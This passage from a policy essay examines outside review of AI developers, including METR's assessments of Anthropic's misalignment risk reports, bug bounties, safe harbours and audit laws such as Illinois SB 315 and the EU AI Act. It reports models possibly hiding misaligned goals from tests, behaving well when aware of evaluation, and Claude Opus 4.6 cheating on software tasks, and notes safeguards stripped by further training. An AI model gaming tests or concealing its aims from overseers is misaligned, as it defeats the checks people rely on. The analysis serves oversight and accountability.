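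The same difficulty arises within Claim 3. Anthropic supports it with four subclaims: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes it designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment assessment (a battery of tests and investigations for misaligned behaviour). Each subclaim makes misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", yet together they are supposed to make it "very unlikely". If each one cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of three and the four are independent, together they cut the odds by a factor of 81. But if a single fact, such as a model's skill at hiding its aims, could explain all four, together they may cut the odds by little more than one would alone.

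METR has a method for reviewing such arguments, which it applied in March 2026 to an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work or somebody else's. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether Anthropic supplied enough information for each main claim, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the reviewers agree with it. It also grades every objection as minor, significant, or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a significant one creates real uncertainty about a claim but leaves the conclusion standing, and a critical one would make the reviewers reject the conclusion.

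A reviewer can doubt a premise and still accept the conclusion. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Several of METR's older objections apply to the August argument too:

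- **The alignment assessment.** A model may behave well because it recognises that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. METR had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed. It caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its software tasks, against five for the previous model, although the two sets of runs were not strictly comparable. If the assessment missed small faults, it might have missed larger ones.
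- **Experience with earlier models.** This helps only if the new model resembles the old ones. METR judged, partly from private information about scale and training, that Opus 4.6 differed too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to count for much.
- **Adversarial exercises.** In 2025 Anthropic cited trials in which auditors had successfully found a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model. METR replied that the planted flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger, so the trials revealed little about whether the auditors would catch something rare or subtle.
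- **Missing routes to harm.** The March review found a gap in Anthropic's list of assumptions. Another large developer might use Claude at scale with weaker safeguards, which would give the model more chance to sabotage that company's research.

Anthropic concedes that its models may have stronger covert capabilities or more evaluation awareness than it believes, that their abilities may change suddenly with scale, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. It also had Claude review the assessment.

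### METR's verdict on the August report

On 14 August, Anthropic published the report, which covers the period up to 15 July. The company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

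METR thus accepted the rating but not most of the argument for it. A reason that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. The company would then have to rely on its safeguards and its evidence of alignment, the parts of the argument that the reviewers found least convincing.

Jurkovic and colleagues also read a confidential version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

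### How the arrangement changed

Anthropic commissioned the first of these reviews as a trial run. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe their work as practice for obligations the company might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. The terms of such reviews varied over the next year.

| Review | What METR received | Anthropic's control over publication | Effect on the text |
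|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, evidence behind an earlier decision, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Review before publication under a confidentiality agreement | None |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026 | A supplement with the survey questions, an internal review and some signs of the pace of research | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
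| October 2026 | The internal version of the August report | Redaction and a general veto | Minor changes after feedback from Anthropic |

Access did not grow steadily. The October 2026 review addressed what was probably the most serious question but had the narrowest evidence base, and Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic's veto also became more explicit. In 2025 METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would look only for leaks of confidential information. By March 2026 Anthropic could block the whole review. METR described this power as a feature of a pilot and hoped to remove it.

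Anthropic did not use the veto on any of these four reviews. A veto can still influence reviewers even if it is never used, because they know the developer might block a harsh verdict. METR had one protection against this in the March and May reviews, because Anthropic let it say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. People would have noticed if no review had followed.

METR could confirm little for itself. Its strongest independent evidence came from its own tests of the models, most of which it had not run for these reviews. In 2025 it tried to check what Anthropic told it by using an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that the company had to confirm or deny. These included that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability, and that METR knew of every special tool or setting that made the model more capable. METR asked Anthropic to show the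 answers to Anthropic's employees, so that anyone who spotted an error could object, and got permission to interview staff who had not seen them. By the time of publication it had managed one interview and found no substantial inconsistencies.

METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, allowing for better methods, had gone into one model than into its predecessor. For the May review, METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five survey respondents. In March, METR dropped or softened several objections because of private replies from the company. In one reply, Anthropic wrote that models generally reason openly about their cheating in a certain test. METR had no reason to think such replies were false, but a company that wanted to mislead its reviewers could have done so fairly easily. The reviews look closer to level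 1 than to level 2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale.

METR also tried assessing risk directly instead of reviewing a company's own argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A reviewer who starts from their own account of the danger is less likely to miss something the company left out.

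### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He wants them to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) quotes the commitment in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not one, because it lacks independence, staff and authority.

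Anthropic announced the terms on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff would work inside the company on its equipment. Anthropic would have no veto over what they published and only a limited right to redact it. The review METR published five days later did not benefit from these terms, because work on it had started under the older ones.

The new terms could remove some of the obstacles METR faced earlier. A reviewer with an employee's access could look up the computing figures in the company's records, or talk to the five survey respondents directly. An embedded evaluator can also notice things nobody thought to ask about, whereas reviewers who work from documents depend on the company to recognise which facts are relevant and hand them over.

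More access does not settle how to judge the evidence, however. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies' claims are seldom clear enough to check and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that the models learned in training to do well on those tests. If so, two equally qualified reviewers could read the same files and disagree, and the public would have no way to tell which was right.

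### Reviewing only whether a company follows its own rules

A narrower kind of review requires less of this judgement. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent party assess whether a company follows its own published safety framework. They expect such reviews to make companies more likely to keep their promises, and to reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks are cost, the risk of leaks and possible damage to the company's reputation, so the paper describes versions that range from minimal to comprehensive.

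The reviewer mostly asks factual questions, such as whether staff ran the required tests before a model went into use, who approved the decision and whether the promised safeguards were switched on. The answers can matter a great deal. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A reviewer who checked the company's systems to see where the filters were running could have found this.

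A company can follow a weak framework perfectly, and it can change the framework. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic revised its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. A compliance reviewer would apply the new thresholds without asking whether the old ones were better. Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold can also take as much judgement as a full safety case. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November with much fuller access, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

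## The case for open scrutiny by independent researchers

For its reviews up to October 2026, METR had to rely mostly on what Anthropic chose to share. Supporters of open scrutiny think this weakens any review that a developer arranges, however able the reviewers are. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits in which the developer picked and paid the assessor, set the scope, and sometimes had the power to block a bad result. These conditions also favour quick numerical tests over slower studies of how people use a system. Such a review can mislead even when the developer hides nothing, if it covers only the risks the developer already understands best.

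In open research, anyone interested can choose a question to study. Researchers test a model and publish their method with the result, so anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. Developers and rival researchers can check critics' findings in the same way.

Open research also brings in more people. If each reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of twenty independent reviewers finds it is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent. The real figure is lower because researchers copy each other's methods and miss the same things, so it helps if they have different backgrounds. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists weaknesses that outsiders found in models already on the market. One group found vulnerabilities when models were used in languages with little training text. Others removed a model's safeguards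 by training it further through the developer's own service, without the developer detecting it.

### What it takes to repeat a result

Suppose a developer reports that a new architecture refuses dangerous requests far more reliably than older designs. An outsider who wants to repeat the result first needs the code, or a description complete enough to rebuild the architecture. A summary is not enough, because a summary of the nerve-agent gate, for example, would probably leave out the subtraction that can make it fail.

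An outsider who also has the weights can rerun the developer's test on the same model. This shows whether the model refuses as often as the developer reported, but not whether the architecture is the reason. To test that, the outsider has to train a second model that differs only in having an ordinary architecture, which requires the training recipe, the data and enough computing power. With the data, the outsider can also check whether the training data included the test questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it examined adequately disclosed this overlap.

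An outside researcher also needs the exact test conditions, including the prompts, the number of attempts and any tools the model could use. Ziosi and colleagues warn that small differences in wording or set-up can change a result considerably. The model on a commercial service may change between tests, and when a request fails, the researcher often can't tell whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it.

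### Nine defences against manipulated inputs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 why outsiders should repeat safety tests. They re-examined nine published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer, and defeated six completely and a seventh in part.

Researchers now expect anyone who proposes a defence to test it with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of how the defence works. Surviving only older attacks is weak evidence that a defence works, because a real attacker would adapt to it. Its developers can run adaptive attacks themselves, but an outsider has more reason to try hard to break it.

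### Where a new architecture's score came from

The best documented recent check of a new architecture concerned a claim about capability, not safety. In June 2025 Sapient, a company in Singapore, published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, which describes a model (HRM) with only 27 million weights. One part of the model handles slow planning and another handles fast, detailed computation, a design Sapient based on the brain. Sapient called HRM a "transformative advancement toward universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems". HRM's headline result was a score of 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid.

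In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, describes how it checked HRM's performance. It first ran HRM on 100 puzzles that are not available online. HRM solved 32 per cent in just over nine hours, at a cost of $148.50. A model merely fitted to the public puzzles might have scored 10 per cent or less, so ARC Prize accepted the result as real. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM solved only 2 per cent.

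ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time to find out which parts produced the score. When it replaced HRM's two-part design with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's score, although nobody had tuned it for the task. The extra computation HRM uses may explain part of that gap.

Much more of the score came from a feature that Sapient had barely documented. HRM drafts an answer, decides whether to stop, and if not, feeds the draft back in for another attempt. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points, and the score doubled as the number of passes rose from one to eight. Most of the benefit came from using revision during training. A model trained with revision scored over 15 points higher even when limited to a single pass.

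HRM had also trained on the worked examples from the 400 puzzles used to test it, though not on their answers. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 puzzles from training, the score fell only from 41 to 31 per cent. HRM had therefore mostly learned those particular puzzles. It cannot attempt a puzzle whose identifying code was not in its training data, which makes Sapient's claims of general-purpose reasoning hard to accept.

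ARC Prize didn't have time to train a separate model for each puzzle, which would have been a stricter test, and it didn't repeat some comparisons that Sapient described to it. But it published its code, so anyone who disagrees can run the missing experiments.

The same approach would work for the supposedly safer architecture. If an ordinary model with the same data and safety training refused dangerous requests just as often, the architecture would not be the cause, and a customer who chose the product for its architecture would be relying on a feature that didn't produce the refusals. But ARC Prize could do all this because Sapient had released its code and the model was tiny, and few outsiders could afford to retrain a leading language model even once.

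### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much of this information companies make public. Its latest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and its use after release. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. For six that did not, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves with some help from AI agents, then let the companies respond.

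The Index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, close to the 37 in its first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

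Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, explains that the researchers added indicators and made several others harder to meet. They also scored four companies for the first time, and two of those came joint last. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published its training computation and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon lost 2 points, OpenAI 14 and Mistral 37. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta fell from 60 to 31.

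The score measures only how much a company discloses, so a company with an unsafe model could still score highly. The Index's results also suggest that public scoring can get companies to disclose more. In 2024, when companies first wrote their own reports, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to aim for the top.

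### Terms of service and safe harbours

Even researchers with enough information to test a model may not be allowed to do so. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others forbade much of the work needed to find safety flaws, such as getting past a model's safeguards. A company could close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or sue. Longpre and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people doing research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator copied existing works. The paper also describes researchers who chose less important topics to avoid trouble. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people in the field, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it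 is.

They propose that companies make two promises, which they call safe harbours. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows its published rules. In the United States, it would waive claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and under the part of copyright law that bans getting round technical locks. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, protect users' privacy and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts and would offer an appeal if it did. It could also let universities or non-profits decide which researchers get access, as the University of Michigan already does for some of Meta's social media data.

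Developers may worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what a person did, and that anyone who broke the rules or the law would lose it. They insist that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, since it could then withdraw protection from anyone who embarrassed it. Researchers would still need governments to protect them from criminal prosecution, because a company's promise cannot.

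### What developers have adopted

OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by extending its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action against researchers, grant them limited exemptions from terms of service, and support those sued by others. HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the scheme.

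The largest developers have preferred to control outside testing more closely. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes how OpenAI selects its own network of outside testers and decides what they work on, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for reports of flaws, on these terms:

| Programme | Flaws it accepts | Who can take part | What participants may publish |
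|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public bounty (May 2026) | Security flaws in code and infrastructure, but not jailbreaks | Anyone who follows the rules | Security flaws, after written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Jailbreaks that work across many questions about biological threats | Successful applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | No jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent |
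| OpenAI's safety bounty (March 2026) | Hijacking of AI agents, leaks of company information and similar abuses, but generally not jailbreaks | Researchers who apply | The announcement sets no rule |
| OpenAI's biosafety bounty (July 2026) | Jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Successful applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Whatever the agreement allows |

These programmes give people a reason to look for serious flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak of this kind, and OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 in July. In March, OpenAI (2026) widened its public programme to accept some safety problems that are not conventional security flaws. Anthropic also lets any user report a jailbreak by email.

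In both biological programmes, the company decides who takes part and participants agree to limits on what they can publish, so neither amounts to open scrutiny. There is good reason to keep a method of extracting biological weapons information secret while it still works, but Anthropic's rule also covers jailbreaks it has already fixed, so the public can't learn from participants how often the safeguards failed. In its public bounty, Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith but reserves "final and sole discretion" over who qualifies. Longpre and colleagues had objected to the same wording two years earlier.

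### Reporting flaws to everyone affected

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on a competitor's too, so reporting it to only one developer can leave others exposed. Ziosi and colleagues discuss coordinated reporting, in which reports about AI applications go to a central body. Regulators and civil-society groups could then spot failures that recur across products and decide where to act. Aviation and cybersecurity have similar systems, but existing AI incident databases are voluntary and don't work well together.

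Non-disclosure agreements make coordination harder. Anthropic lets researchers in its public bounty report similar security flaws to other organisations, but participants in its model safety bounty may not share a jailbreak outside the programme without consent. The rules make no exception for warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Safe harbours protect people who test models they can already use, but the strongest models are unreleased. Freedom to publish does not help a university researcher test a model that exists only on the company's computers. Expert reviewers inside the company have a clear advantage in testing these models.

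Advocates of open research can reply that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, allow much fuller checks. A researcher can keep a fixed copy, inspect its internal states and repeat a test years later without risking a suspended account. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts these models only about four months behind the best commercial ones. Developers often use similar methods, so if a technique for making models honest fails on an open-weight model, people have reason to doubt that it works on other models.

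But a technique's success on an open-weight model is weak evidence that it will work on a stronger model trained differently. The four-month gap is also measured against released models, so the gap to the leading developers' internal models is presumably wider.

Even open-weight models rarely allow a complete check. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the data recipe needed to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Outsiders can measure how these models behave, but they can't do what ARC Prize did with HRM and retrain them under the original conditions to find out why. A public consortium in Switzerland has released a national model with its weights, data and training code, so full disclosure is possible for a developer that wants it.

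## The case for audits required by law or public agreement

Most outside reviews of AI developers depend on the developer's consent. A developer that agrees to a review can later show reviewers fewer documents, change the questions or end the arrangement. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reviews in October 2026, but no law stops it from asking for the veto back. Supporters of compulsory audits want rules to settle what reviewers may see, what standards they apply and what the public gets to read.

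Competition between developers strengthens the case for required audits. A thorough review takes up staff time, may delay a release and may find something embarrassing. A developer that accepts one alone takes on burdens its rivals avoid. If every large developer has to accept the same review, none of them falls behind the others because of it.

A developer's control over publication can also mislead readers even when every review is honest. If half of all reviews were critical and developers blocked them, every published review would be favourable, and readers would conclude that reviewers rarely find problems.

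Government reviews have a similar weakness if their terms are secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for federal officials to examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reported that participation is voluntary for developers. The process was confidential, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the framework. Unless it is published, the public can't tell what officials look for or what would count as failing.

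### What each instrument requires

The laws mostly cover models above a certain amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations.

| Instrument | Developers covered | Who may review | Guaranteed access | What the public sees | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Revenue above $500 million and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | All materials reasonably necessary | A summary and a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
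| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | As in Illinois | Anyone the developer chooses, if it wants a review | None | The safety framework, and how far outsiders took part in assessments | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in Illinois | As in California | None | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission, or independent experts it appoints | The model, through programming interfaces or other means, including source code | No duty to publish the evaluation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
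| EU code of practice | Signatories with such models | Qualified independent evaluators | Enough to carry out the evaluation | Summaries, where they help to deal with the risk | None of its own |
| Draft Great American AI Act | As in Illinois | Organisations with a federal licence | Records, staff and systems, on request | The safety framework and combined findings, but not audit reports | $1 million per violation per day |

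Only Illinois legally requires AI developers both to hire an auditor and to publish the result. DLA Piper (2026) confirms that its law is the only American AI law that requires third-party audits.

### What an Illinois auditor would check

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, protects unreleased weights, and manages the risks of using its own models internally.

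The auditor assesses whether the developer has complied. Suppose the developer with the nerve-agent gate promises in its framework that the gate runs on every copy of the model. The auditor would look for copies without it and report any material departure from the promise. The auditor need not judge how well the gate works. If users can get nerve-agent instructions in Portuguese, the auditor need only check that the developer reviewed its safeguards as it had described.

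The developer picks and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. The Act guarantees the auditor access to "materials", including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under it, but does not expressly mention interviews or tests of the model. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

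The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it can't withhold the whole report, and it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy.

The fines are small for companies of this size. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue, for example when a developer skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

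The computing threshold may be the larger weakness. A model is exempt from the audit, however capable it is, if its original training run and later training together use fewer than 10²⁶ operations. As methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with fewer operations.

### Disclosure in California and New York

Illinois took most of its definitions and thresholds from the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Those two laws require developers to describe their approach to outside assessment and to state how much outside evaluators were involved with each new model, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that it used none.

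*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in measures that don't work, while delay leaves people exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind these practices so that government bodies can check it. Lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules later.

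This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it depends on somebody checking the disclosures. Singer and colleagues accept that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports the law requires.

### The European Commission's power to test models itself

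Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the disclosure laws of California and New York. The grouping fairly describes much of what developers have to do, but the Act also lets a public authority examine a model directly, which none of the American state laws allows.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. A developer that refuses access can be fined for the refusal alone. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission may also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall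 the model. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

The Commission may use this power but does not have to, so a developer could go for years without an evaluation. The code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, partly fills the gap. Its signatories promise to have independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as another they have already assessed, or they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become a common excuse while qualified evaluators are scarce. Meta declined to sign the code when it appeared in 2025, though the Act still applies to Meta.

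### Licensed verifiers in the draft federal law

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would require large developers to hire an "independent verification organization" within a year of the law's passage and twice a year after that. The verifier would check compliance, as in Illinois, and also judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, including whether a safeguard against nerve-agent requests fails when the request is in Portuguese.

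The draft treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. This test could be very lenient. A model with a 1 per cent chance of causing 10,000 deaths would pass if its medical uses were expected to save 1,000 lives, because the expected loss is 100 lives. A verifier would also need some way to compare lives with economic benefits, and the draft provides none.

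The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit their proposed tests and methods. The Center would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, or if advances in technology made the verifier's methods obsolete.

Verifiers would also have to act between audits. If a verifier concluded that new abilities or changes to a model had invalidated an earlier finding, it would have seven days to report this to the Center. The developer would then have seven days to respond. This resembles the expiry rule that Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits.

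Under the draft, a developer that refused access would face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The reports would go to the Center and be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The public would get only periodic summaries of combined findings, which is less information than Illinois provides, though the draft gives verifiers more access.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, and hire an external auditor or evaluator to assess them too. An independent committee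 of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The two-page accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
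- **By 31 January 2027**, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

The accord remains voluntary and has no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards to audit against. The auditors will report to the board committee, and the four commitments don't require publication. The accord also doesn't define what counts as independent. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but said that AI companies should police themselves. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called it "nonbinding".

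A voluntary agreement does have the advantage of speed. The six companies are due to hire auditors about three months after signing, while the Illinois law allows almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start" in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and the accord's text acknowledges that governments may eventually turn the measures into law.

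### A standards body for the industry

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a joint body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private organisation that supervises stockbrokers and is overseen by a government commission. It has power over stockbrokers because the law requires nearly all of them to join and it can fine or expel them. An AI body without compulsory membership could offer common tests, but a company that disliked the results could leave.

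Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested instead that the leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them and to learn each other's secrets. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to accept embedded evaluators.

### Should the law wait for standards?

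Opponents of compulsory audits can object that nobody has agreed on what auditors should look for. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports audits, accepts in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that only one framework for managing AI risk is generally recognised. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, published it in 2023, and companies use it voluntarily. The Illinois law directs auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these are far better developed for company accounts than for AI safety. An auditor might choose undemanding criteria, and the developer could then advertise a clean report that provides little evidence of safety.

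The objection is weak against compliance audits, which mostly involve factual questions. It applies more strongly to the federal draft, under which verifiers would judge whether safeguards are adequate. Licensing would shift the difficulty to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have to decide within about a year whose methods are good enough.

Waiting also delays progress in auditing, because auditors learn which checks work by carrying them out, and they can't do that without access. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to guarantee access and publication now, and to take longer to set the standards developers must meet to pass.

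Some states are already working on the standards. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to form working groups that write standards and procedures for verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study auditor licensing, which may lead to a bill in early 2027.

### Cost to small firms

Audits cost money, and a requirement that a giant company could easily afford might ruin a start-up. The Illinois law and the federal draft avoid this by requiring audits only of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Very few small firms could afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations anyway. In Illinois a smaller developer that did so would still have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents.

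Under the exemption, a company with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could train one of the world's most dangerous models without an audit. A test based on spending or on the model's abilities would cover such a company, though abilities are harder to measure than revenue.

### Box-ticking

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside assessments could become "a checkbox exercise". She pointed to failures of third-party assessment in finance and aviation. To avoid this, she wants measurement standards, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix any problems found, and clear responsibilities.

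The existing texts are weakest on the duty to fix problems. In Illinois, the auditor recommends improvements, and the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework but not for having a poor one. Under the federal draft, the developer would have to report what it has done in response to the findings, "if any", and later regulations would determine when it has to act. The European Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, but the Commission would first have to identify that risk.

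Supporters reply that auditors have their reputations to protect. The Transparency Coalition points to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. But the risk of ruin hadn't stopped Andersen from approving the accounts. The federal draft would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This might persuade more firms to become verifiers, but the main penalty for careless work would be losing their licence.

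### State and federal rules

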